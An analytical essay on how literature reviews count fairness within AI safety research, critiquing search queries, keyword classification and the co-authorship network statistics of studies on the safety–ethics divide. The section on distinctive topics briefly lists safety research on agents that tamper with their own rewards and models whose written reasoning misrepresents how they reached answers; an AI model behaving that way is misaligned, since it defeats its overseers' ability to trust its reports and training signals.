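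The category probably misses some fairness research, because each paper could have only one label. A test of whether a language model rates women lower, for example, could just as well belong to "Testing and Evaluation". Fairness research on simpler classifiers, the kind that Hardt and colleagues wrote about, is mostly missing because a paper had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" to be among the 9,439, unless it came from Anthropic's or OpenAI's own website. The work is also harder to repeat because Strauss and colleagues give three different names for the OpenAI model that sorted the papers.

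The review included a separate keyword search for commercial uses of AI, with terms such as "hiring" and "recruiting" as well as words about advertising and marketing. With credit divided for papers whose authors were at several institutions, the total was 21 papers, and 28% of these counted as safety and reliability research. Most of the others may have been about using AI for business, but the number is low for tools that so many employers use.

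A search can also find work on fairness without using fairness as a search term. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked for documents that classify AI risks. Their query combined AI terms with "framework", "review" or "taxonom*", and with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They ran it in April 2024 on Scopus and seven preprint databases. From the 74 documents they included, they extracted 1,725 risks and sorted them into seven domains, the first of which is discrimination and toxicity. Two of its three subdomains are about unfair treatment and unequal performance across groups.

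Fairness appears in Slattery and colleagues' results because people who list the harms of AI usually include discrimination. But they excluded any document devoted to a single category of risk, and the example they give is a document solely about types of unfair decision-making. They added this rule after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rule suits a study of broad classifications, but it means their database doesn't show how much research there is on fairness, since papers solely about hiring bias would be excluded however many there were.

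Only 21 of the 74 documents came from the search string. Another 13 came from following citations, and 40 came from experts' suggestions. Survey authors who rely on experts should therefore consider which fields those experts work in, since experts who all work on alignment are unlikely to suggest much about fairness.

*SafetyPrompts*, a systematic review of 144 open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models, used what its abstract calls an "iterative and community-driven process" rather than starting from a fixed query. It covers topics from bias and toxic content to catastrophic risk. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a systematic review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), also includes "biases" in its subtitle. Reviewers of language models seem more willing than other reviewers to treat bias as a safety topic, perhaps because developers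 test for bias and other harmful output together.

| Review | How it selected the topic | Place of fairness in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | "safe*", "robust*" or "align*" | No risk type of its own |
| Strauss and colleagues | 23 terms, including "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", then a language model | One of eight categories |
| Slattery and colleagues | "risk", "harm" or "hazard", with terms for classifications | Part of the first of seven domains |
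| *SafetyPrompts* | Iterative, community-driven collection | Within the stated scope |

None of these reviews gives a reliable figure for how much AI safety research is about fairness. Strauss and colleagues come closest, but they cover only eleven institutions and one kind of AI.

### Adding "fair*" and "bias*" to the query

Adding "fair*" and "bias*" to the second group of terms would find many of the missing papers, but also many that have nothing to do with fairness. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average in one direction, whether or not it harms anyone. In a neural network, a bias is one of the numbers that the model adjusts in training. Many abstracts also mention a "fair comparison" with earlier methods. The next table lists typical phrases that an abstract might contain.

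| Phrase in an abstract | Matching term | Fairness research? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in résumé screening | bias* | Yes |
| The trade-off between bias and variance | bias* | No, it concerns prediction error |
| The weights and biases of the network | bias* | No, these are parameters |
| Position bias in a model that grades answers | bias* | No, the model favours whichever answer comes first |
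| Fair sharing of bandwidth among phones | fair* | No, though it is a kind of fairness |
| FAIR data principles | fair* | No, this is an acronym about making data reusable |
| Debiased word embeddings | None | Usually |
| Disparate impact in lending | None | Yes |

Reviewers of bias research have faced this problem on a large scale. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) searched titles, abstracts and keywords across twelve databases and conference series for the single word "bias" and found 16,464 papers. At two minutes per abstract, one person would need about 550 hours to screen them all, compared with about 90 hours for the 2,783 papers in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. The researchers instead sorted the papers into topics by computer and discarded whole topics that were unrelated, too abstract or noisy. This saves a lot of time, but it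 can discard a relevant paper because most of the papers grouped with it are irrelevant.

*Whose fairness?* (2026) used a narrower query. It required "bias" to appear together with "decision-making" and terms for AI systems, then checked the results by hand and kept 692 papers. This query suits studies of hiring and lending but could miss papers on a biased image generator, which makes no decision about anyone. The paper made up for some of this by following citations and searching the proceedings of ACM FAccT separately.

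Catching some false matches takes a human reader, or at least a clear written rule. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, included papers on bias related to human identity and on slanted content, such as political bias. It excluded papers on position, frequency, recency and demonstration bias. (Recency bias is a model's tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last in the prompt.) Research on these four can help make a model reliable, so a safety survey might still include it, but it should not count as fairness research.

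For a survey of AI safety, a compromise might be to accept "fairness" and "unfair*" anywhere, but "bias*" only when it is close to a word for a social group. In Web of Science, the second group of terms could then look like this:

```
(safe* OR robust* OR align* OR fairness OR unfair* OR debias*
OR "disparate impact"
OR (bias* NEAR/5 (gender OR racial OR ethnic* OR disab*)))
```

This is only a sketch, and it would need testing on papers that the survey should find. It misses one such paper, by Hardt and colleagues, because the abstract uses "discrimination" rather than "fairness". Adding "discriminat*" would bring in many papers on discriminative models, a standard type of classifier. Adding "sensitive attribute" and "protected group", which also appear in the abstract but are rare outside fairness research, would find the paper and bring in few irrelevant ones.

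Slattery and colleagues ran a similar test on their screening software, which learns from the reviewers' decisions and shows them the most promising papers first. Of four key papers they knew it should find, it had shown them three by the time they were ready to stop, but the fourth was several thousand places further down the list. When they switched to a different model, the fourth paper appeared within the first two records. An author who includes a few fairness papers in such a test will learn early whether the search or the software is missing the topic.

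With a better query but the same exclusion rules, the survey would find hundreds of fairness papers and then discard most of them for not being motivated by safety. To keep them, the motivation rule would have to specify which harms count, for instance by accepting any paper that aims to prevent injury, unfair treatment or loss of control.

Even then, the share of fairness papers in the results would depend heavily on the search. Adding the 692 papers from *Whose fairness?* to the 383 safety papers would bring fairness to about 64% of the total, ignoring any overlap and the different dates of the two searches. In the original search, fairness barely appeared. A survey that reports such a percentage should print the full query next to it.

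## Sorting papers into safety and ethics, and measuring the gap

Measuring the gap between safety and ethics research requires labelling each paper, and the labels can influence the answer as much as the search terms used to find them. Roytburg and Miller made the first large-scale attempt in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a preprint from December 2025 that came out in conference proceedings in July 2026. They labelled 6,442 papers, linked co-authors, and concluded that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field. They call this a "schism" and use it to argue for shared venues and research programmes, but their data support a weaker conclusion.

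### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller started with the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four were on machine learning, five were on natural language processing, and three were AIES, FAccT and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each paper had to pass two filters. First, it had to contain at least one term from a list of safety keywords or a list of ethics keywords. Then they used a language model to determine from its title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.

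| Conference | All papers | After keywords | After language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five language conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 |

The middle column actually adds up to 11,746, but the difference is too small to matter.

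AIES and FAccT supplied 1.4% of the papers at the start and 21% at the end. Safety research has no equivalent venue in the data, since SaTML is small and mostly about security. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they have not been reviewed and many later appear at a conference, so they would be counted twice. This is reasonable, but the network therefore misses any collaboration that led only to a preprint, a company report or a journal article, and safety researchers publish many preprints and company reports. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were also not yet available, so the fall from 1,871 papers in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025 is not a decline in research.

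### The score and the word "transparency"

The label depends on a simple score:

score = safety keyword matches / (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, a paper with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Suppose an abstract describes using interpretability to find gender bias in a model that ranks job applicants. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "gender bias" is on the ethics list, so the score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the paper is mixed. If the abstract also contains "debiasing", another ethics term, the score falls to 1/3, but the paper is still mixed. A single term from the other list makes a paper mixed, however many terms it has from the first.

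The labels therefore depend on which list each word is on. Roytburg and Miller put "transparency" on the ethics list, but "interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" on the safety list. All four terms can describe the same research on how a model reaches its decisions. The next table gives the labels of four imaginary abstracts before and after "transparency" moves to the safety list.

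| Keywords in the abstract | Score and label now | Score and label after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, gender bias | 1/2, mixed | 1/2, mixed |
| Interpretability, transparency | 1/2, mixed | 2/2, pure safety |
| Gender bias, transparency | 0/2, pure ethics | 1/2, mixed |
| Transparency | 0/1, pure ethics | 1/1, pure safety |

Three of the four labels change, and the paper in the last row moves from one field to the other even though its text is the same.

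Other entries are just as debatable. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper about testing a hiring model for racial bias would be classed as mixed. The ethics list includes phrases like "AI fairness" and "group fairness" but not "fairness" alone. Judged by its title, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* would be classed as pure safety, although it is about discrimination in hiring. It would probably not be if its abstract included the phrase "gender bias" or "racial bias".

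Roytburg and Miller took their terms from surveys of AI safety and AI ethics, and a graduate researcher from each field reviewed the lists. Roytburg and Miller report 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, but the lists in their appendix have only about 80 each.

The language model also assigned every paper to a category, using written definitions rather than keywords. Its instructions give a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of safety research. But if such a paper dealt with hate speech, that term would count towards ethics because it is on the ethics keyword list. Roytburg and Miller based the final labels on the keywords, so a disagreement between the two methods would not have affected the results. Comparing the two sets of labels would have been an easy way to check them.

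The gap could look very different, or not appear at all, under other sorting rules. Strauss and colleagues treat ethics and bias as one category within safety and reliability research, so their data can't show a gap between safety and a separate ethics field. Under ETO's definition, the imaginary paper on gender bias would count as a safety paper. *Whose Safety?*, by contrast, puts reliability and explainability in a separate class, so many of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers would count as neither safety nor ethics. It classifies 2,182 papers as safety research, out of 69,290 from nine of the conferences Roytburg and Miller covered and one other. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers in a set that leaves out the latest NeurIPS and ICML.

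### How often the keywords were wrong

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones from NeurIPS. The safety keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers. But the false positive rates, the shares of irrelevant papers flagged, were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics.

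These rates are much worse than they sound, because most papers at a general conference are about neither subject. Safety and ethics each make up about 3% of the original 102,329 papers, judging by the final labels. The next table applies the rates to 10,000 papers, 300 of which are relevant to the list.

| | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers flagged | Relevant share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
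| Safety keywords | 272 of 300 | 4,006 of 9,700 | 6% |
| Ethics keywords | 240 of 300 | 5,432 of 9,700 | 4% |

In a test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant papers, about 69% of the papers that the safety keywords flag would be relevant. In a real set of proceedings, 6% would be, because there are few safety papers and thousands of others that happen to contain a word like "testing". Roytburg and Miller therefore needed a second filter.

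Keywords work better when a field has its own vocabulary. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compares keywords with a language model for finding AI papers in the scientific literature. If the model's answers are treated as correct, the keywords wrongly flagged only 2.1% of the papers that weren't about AI, and 79.4% of the papers they flagged were about AI. They still missed 38% of the AI papers, often because the abstract described the work in another science's terms. Keyword searches for safety and ethics papers have both problems, wrong matches and missed papers, because researchers in these fields use ordinary words and don't all use the same ones.

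The published error rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of papers that passed. If the safety keywords flagged 41.3% of unrelated NeurIPS papers, they should have flagged about 6,400 of the 15,407, and the ethics keywords even more, but the two lists together flagged only 1,970. False positives from the other field, such as ethics papers that contained a safety term, probably don't explain the difference, because a large share of the final papers would then be mixed, and only 9.5% are. More likely, Roytburg and Miller's final search was stricter than the one they tested. If so, it let in fewer irrelevant papers than the test suggests, but it may also have missed more relevant ones, which the language model could not recover because it received only the papers that passed the search.

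The second filter seems to have worked well. Roytburg and Miller used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the papers in batches of eight, and then checked 120 of its decisions from three conferences. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 111 of them, and the model agreed with one annotator on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. But 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120, so it appears to be the uncorrected rate. The true kappa would be lower, though probably still high. This check covers whether a paper belongs in the data, not whether its safety or ethics label is right.

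### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller scored each author based on all of that person's papers, then kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about 22% of the total. In their co-authorship network, a link joins two authors who wrote a paper together, and homophily is the share of links that join people of the same group. Overall homophily was 83.1%. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the corresponding share for ethics authors was 68.2%.

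The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups, but only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller do not spell out which links they included, but this can therefore be worked out from the three percentages.

Let the number of links between safety and ethics authors be 1, and measure everything else relative to that. If 73.5% of the links involving safety authors stay within safety, there are 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 such links. Within ethics there are 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14. The overall homophily is then

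(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is exactly the published figure, although the calculation has no place for mixed authors. If links to mixed authors had counted as a third kind, the total would have been lower. For example, if each group had as many links to mixed authors as to the other group, the same 73.5% and 68.2% would give at most 77% overall. The three figures fit together only if the calculation leaves out all links that touch an author labelled as mixed.

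Mixed authors make up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564). Roytburg and Miller write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be the share of all collaborations when most authors in the network are mixed.

Leaving these authors out doesn't quite explain the result either. Under the scoring rule, pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so the two groups can't share a paper and can't be linked. If only pure authors remained, homophily would be 100% by definition. But the calculation includes links between the two sides, so Roytburg and Miller may have assigned each mixed author to the side where most of that person's keywords were. The 83.1% would then describe people who lean towards one field, many of whom have also worked on the other.

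The share of mixed authors is a rough measure of how separate the fields are. If an author's two papers were picked at random from the 6,442, that author would have about a 59% chance of being mixed, and the chance would be higher for someone with three or more papers. The actual share is 51%, which suggests that researchers specialise but many still publish in both fields at some point.

### Comparing homophily with chance

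A high percentage of links within groups may mean little by itself. If a field is 80% men and people choose their co-authors without regard to gender, 68% of the links will still join people of the same gender (0.8² + 0.2²). Researchers therefore compare homophily with a baseline. In one common method, they keep the network fixed, shuffle the labels among the people many times, and record how much homophily appears by chance.

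Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, used this method on about 5,300 computer science professors in the United States. Links between two men or between two women were no more common than when the gender labels were shuffled. Links within the three largest racial groups were significantly more common than expected by chance. The test can therefore distinguish a real pattern from one that only reflects group size.

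Roytburg and Miller's homophily passes it easily. With the link counts above, safety authors have about 55% of all the link ends and ethics authors have 45%, so random mixing would give 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%. The observed figure is 83.1%. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed a standard way to express such a difference:

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

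The coefficient is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when every link stays within a group. Here it is about 0.66. Newman found 0.62 for race among sexual partners in a San Francisco study, and 0.59 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their regional conference.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. The same calculation reproduces this network's overall homophily of 71.2%, so it too seems to have had only two groups.

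| Network | Within safety | Within ethics | Between the two | Homophily | Random mixing | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2.77 | 2.14 | 1 | 83.1% | 51% | 0.66 |
| Papers | 0.87 | 1.60 | 1 | 71.2% | 52% | 0.40 |

In the network of papers, more than half of the links involving a safety paper lead to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily in this network to a few authors who work in both fields and so connect whole clusters of papers. It could also be lower because so many authors are mixed, and each connects papers of both kinds.

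### Why shuffled labels are too easy a test

An author's label in this network comes from the same papers that create the links, so unlike race or gender, it depends on whom the author writes with. Writing a safety paper together makes both authors more likely to count as safety authors, whatever else they do.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two co-authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together. A coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label that fits most of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety, an author gets the ethics label only if both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. The two authors therefore get the same label with a probability of (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. If they wrote two of the three papers together, the probability is 75%. Shuffling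 the labels among authors would give a baseline of 50% in both cases, so the test would show homophily between people who had no preference.

A fairer baseline would come from shuffling the labels among the papers, recomputing each author's label, and then measuring homophily. That baseline would probably be well above 51%, though it is hard to guess whether it would come near 83.1%. The published version of *Mind the Gap!* links to the code and the filtered data, so others could run this test.

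Specialisation is another complication. In *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied about 250,000 papers from the JSTOR archive and separated three sources of homophily. Some comes from the structure of the data, such as the number of authors per paper. Some comes from composition, because if one specialism has many women and another has few, women will often write with women just by working within their specialism. The remainder, which they call behavioural homophily, may reflect a preference about gender. In their example, people in each of two small fields write with the other gender slightly more than expected, but the combined data show strong homophily.

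To allow for composition, Wang and colleagues randomly moved authors between papers, mostly within their own narrow field. Of the 280 mid-sized fields they tested, 157 had significant homophily when they ignored composition, but only 82 did when they allowed for it.

The safety and ethics papers also come from many specialisms. Someone who trains robots by trial and error will mostly write with others who do the same, and their papers are more likely to match safety terms than ethics terms. Papers by someone who studies how people use language online are more likely to match "hate speech" or "misinformation". These two researchers might never work together even without a dispute between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller didn't separate this effect from the rest. They also give no figure for another pair of subfields, such as computer vision and language, so we can't tell whether safety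 and ethics are further apart than any two specialisms in machine learning.

### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains ran through the authors with the most co-authorship links. They compared the result with two baselines, one that shuffled the labels and one that rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same.

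| Share of connecting paths | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 88.1% sounds dramatic, but if the labels "safety" and "ethics" went to authors at random, the top 5% would still carry 86.4% of the paths. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. Nearly all of the concentration is a property of the network and has little to do with the two fields. Such concentration is common in science. In a study of physicists' co-authorship, *Who is the best connected scientist?*, an average of 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator. (The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5%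 of "papers", but the figure is for authors.)

The argument that the connection is fragile has the same weakness. Roytburg and Miller report that the share of paths through the top 1% of authors fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 should remove all of them, and the share also fell to zero in both baselines. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors reduced connectivity by 37 percentage points, less than the 39 points with shuffled labels or the 59 with rewired links, although Roytburg and Miller write that it fell much faster than in the baselines.

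### Distances between researchers

The last results are about how many steps separate one author from another, where each step goes from a person to a co-author.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The difference is real, but pairs of ethics researchers connect even less often, at 15.0%. If a gap between the fields were the only cause, ethics researchers should be closer to one another than to safety researchers. Much of the low figure seems to come from ethics researchers being less connected to everybody, including one another. They may work in smaller teams,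 or belong to law and social science departments whose members rarely publish at these conferences.

Roytburg and Miller compare 16.9% with 19.3%, the mean of the two within-field figures. Averaging hides the fact that this mean is high only because safety researchers are so well connected. Within seven steps, the difference from the mean is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

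The gap is clearest at three steps, where safety–ethics pairs connect less often than pairs within either field. Even this gap may be partly due to the labels. If these figures are for pure authors, a safety author and an ethics author can never be direct co-authors, so every path between them needs at least two steps, while two safety authors may need only one.

### How much of the divide survives

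The sorting of co-authors is the strongest network result. Homophily of 83.1% is so far above 51% that neither shared papers nor ordinary specialisation is likely to explain all of the difference, though together they might explain a good part of it. The finding that a few people connect the fields isn't specific to safety and ethics, because shuffled labels give almost the same figures. The finding that the fields are farther apart holds only for short paths.

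What people publish and where they publish it may be better evidence of a divide, and using it doesn't require labeling every author. *Whose Safety?* identifies 254 papers that focus on race. Of these, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study, and only 3 of the 254 described racial harm in terms of safety. The concentration at ethics conferences doesn't depend on how the researchers defined safety.

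Other results in the same study depend more on definitions. It reports that 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, and that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Since the study's instructions assign research on discrimination to ethics, a paper on racial bias in a hiring model would nearly always count as ethics, even if its authors thought of it as safety research. That rule partly explains why so few safety papers mention race.

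## Topics that both literatures study

Safety and ethics researchers can work on the same problems even if they seldom write papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the topics of the two literatures, so it is more useful than co-authorship data to a survey author deciding what to list under both.

The study covered 1,775 ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the research team started with the 383 papers from its earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 laboratories and other organisations, such as Anthropic, Google Research and RAND. The team listed risks and remedies for each field. One member then labelled every paper from its title and abstract, choosing up to three risks and three remedies. Each paper was labelled twice, first with the list for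 its own field and then with both lists together. An ethics paper could therefore get a safety label in the second round, and labels that were often applied to papers from the other field pointed to shared topics.

### Distinctive and shared topics

Bias in automated decisions is the most common label among the ethics papers, applying to 843 of them, nearly half. The most common safety label, "suboptimal modeling choices", applies to only 282 papers, so the safety literature is more spread out across topics.

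Some topics appear almost entirely in one literature. Only ethics researchers write much about recourse, software that monitors workers, environmental costs, or the difference between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is. Only safety researchers write much about agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves, or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. The methods differ too. Designing systems with the people they affect is a remedy in 290 ethics papers, while the closest safety label, asking stakeholders for their requirements, applies to 29 safety papers.

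The table lists seven topics that both fields study. For each one, it gives the closest pair of labels and the number of papers with each label.

| Shared topic | Ethics label | Papers | Safety label | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Missing or unusable explanations | 152 | Lack of interpretability | 132 |
| Benchmarks | Unreliable benchmarks | 46 | Inflated or irreproducible benchmarks | 123 |
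| Governance | Internal and external audits | 153 | Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Data transparency | Data provenance | 35 | Model provenance and audit trails | 39 |
| Distribution shift | Fairness under distribution shift | 78 | Generalising to unfamiliar data | 217 |
| Misuse | Jailbreaking and cyberattacks | 7 | Jailbreaking | 82 |
| Learning human values | Eliciting preferences and values | 114 | Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning | 122 |

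The paired labels don't match exactly, so small differences between the numbers mean little. Interpretability, governance and the learning of human values each have more than a hundred papers in each literature, so a survey author has good reason to list them under both areas. Papers on misuse are split much less evenly. Ethics researchers have taken up the topic mainly since 2024, and for now a cross-reference from the safety entry would probably be enough.

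Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that abstracts in the two fields have grown more alike over time, mostly because safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Another possible cause is that both fields now write about chatbots. Similar abstracts are therefore a poor reason to add a topic to the shared list.

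### Two shared problems from each side

Ethics and safety researchers both study interpretability. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold a system to account when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. If a hiring model rejects an applicant, for example, an ethics researcher might ask what the employer should tell her. One answer is a counterfactual explanation, such as that the model would have accepted her with two more years of experience. The explanation is good if she can understand it and act on it. A safety researcher is more likely to ask what happens inside the model. One method is circuit analysis, in which researchers look for a small set of connected parts that together perform a task, then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes.

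The two kinds of explanation can't replace each other, but the fields share some techniques. A counterfactual can accurately describe what would have changed the decision on a job applicant even if nobody knows how the model weighs experience, and a complete map of the circuit would give the applicant nothing to act on. Researchers in both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, and autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity in a form that is easier to study. Ethics researchers search that activity for bias, while safety researchers search it for the concepts a model uses. The 2025 study that reduced hiring bias by changing a model's internal activity would fit in either literature. A survey could describe the techniques once and say for each paper who the explanation is meant for.

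Distribution shift means that a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Safety researchers mostly ask whether its performance declines, while ethics researchers ask whether it declines more for some groups than for others. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a hiring model accepts 60% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women in the city where it was trained, and an employer then uses it in two other cities, each with as many qualified women as qualified men. If it accepts 50% of each group in the first city, its performance has declined equally for both. If it accepts 70% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women in the second, it still accepts 60% of qualified applicants overall, but it now accepts fewer of the women than before.

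| | Qualified men accepted | Qualified women accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original city | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second city | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Third city | 70% | 50% | 60% |

In the second city, the model performs worse than before but still satisfies equal opportunity. In the third, the average hasn't changed, so a robustness test that reports only the average wouldn't detect that women now do much worse than men. A survey author who files all work on distribution shift under safety could easily miss the papers that look for failures like the one in the third city.

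The two literatures also emphasise different parts of the remaining topics. On human values, ethics researchers concentrate on finding out different people's views, while safety researchers concentrate on how a system can learn a goal from behaviour or feedback. Both groups criticise bad benchmarks, but ethics researchers worry about whether a metric captures unfairness, and safety researchers about whether a score reflects real ability. In governance, ethics papers deal more with liability, and safety papers with keeping a system reliable throughout its life. On the origins of training data, ethics research covers consent, ownership and abusive content, while safety research covers what models memorise and how well they generalise.

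### Four modes of engagement

A paper can share a topic with the other field without mentioning that field. To measure how often researchers respond to each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales.

| Score | Engagement | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never discusses the other field as a field | Stays within one field's way of framing problems |
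| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both without connecting the fields' concerns |
| 3 | Discusses its positions as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes it the central topic | Builds a joint framework, method or proposal |

The model also had to give a short rationale and quote its evidence. Its instructions were not to count a shared topic as engagement. For example, an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback gets a 1 for engagement unless it discusses AI safety as a field or how that field relates to ethics.

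High and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers bring both fields' concerns into one paper but don't examine where the fields disagree. In one project, for example, members of the public deliberated about how a language model should behave. In radical confrontation, researchers engage with the other field mainly to discredit it. One ethics paper, for instance, calls loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". In critical bridging, researchers take the disagreements seriously while looking for work the fields can do together. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, argued in a 2020 paper that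 dividing research into near-term and long-term "risks causing confusion and fuelling conflict".

The 3,392 disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, and the remaining 163 fall into the other three modes. Of those 163, 72 are coexistence papers, which score low on engagement. Only the other 91, or 2.6% of the total, discuss the other field's positions at any length.

The 95.4% figure can't show whether the two fields communicate unusually little because, as with the co-authorship figures, there is no other pair of fields to compare it with. Most of the papers that don't engage with the other field are narrow technical or empirical studies. A researcher who has found a better way to train a classifier on wrongly labelled data has little reason to discuss AI ethics, and probably doesn't discuss robotics or economics either. The figure also isn't evidence against listing topics under both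 areas, since the scoring deliberately ignored shared topics.

Agreement on the scoring was not very good at first, with kappa values of 0.48 and 0.38 for the two scales. After Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh revised their judgements, these rose to 0.68 and 0.62. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The earlier figures are the better guide to how consistently a newcomer could apply the scales, because people who reconsider their answers tend to converge whether or not the new answers are better.

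Classification errors would hardly affect the 95.4% share of disengaged papers, but they could substantially change the shares of the other groups. If the language model wrongly classified just 1% of the papers it labeled disengaged, 34 papers would have to move, more than the radical confrontation group contains. A survey author can safely say that papers in these collections rarely discuss the other field, but it would be riskier to say that bridging is nearly twice as common as confrontation.

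### Fairness in the papers outside disengagement

Papers in the other three modes cite discrimination as a risk more often than the disengaged papers do (41.67% to 50.00%, depending on the mode, against 35.43%), but they contribute fairness methods less often (18.06% to 25.00%, against 29.71%).

These percentages come from small groups. Given the group sizes, the 50.00% must be 16 of the 32 confrontation papers, and the 18.06% must be 13 of the 72 coexistence papers. At the rate found among disengaged papers, about 21 of those 72 would be expected. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each difference because a few categories will differ by chance when many are compared. Tested alone, a gap as large as the one in coexistence papers would occur by chance roughly one time in thirty, which is suggestive at best.

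If the pattern is real, the obvious explanation is that many of these papers argue about policy or values and mention discrimination as a reason for concern, not as something to measure or reduce. The labels may also explain some of the pattern. The discrimination category includes toxicity, moral dilemmas, moral differences between cultures and neglect of metaethics, the study of what morality is. A philosophical paper on whose values an AI system should follow could therefore count as citing discrimination without mentioning any group that a system treats unfairly.

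A separate coding of the full texts, which recorded only what was central to each paper, gives some support to this suspicion. It found that algorithmic bias was central to 35% of the coexistence papers, 28% of the confrontation papers and 27% of the bridging papers. The confrontation figure is little more than half of the 50.00% above. If a safety paper's abstract mentions discrimination, it is worth checking what the paper does about it before listing the paper as fairness research in a survey.

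### Where safeguards conflict

When a survey describes each safeguard under its own heading, readers can miss that one safeguard makes another harder to achieve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of toxicity reduction, which can disadvantage marginalised groups. They take this example from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which lists 21 risks and puts discrimination and toxic language together in its first group.

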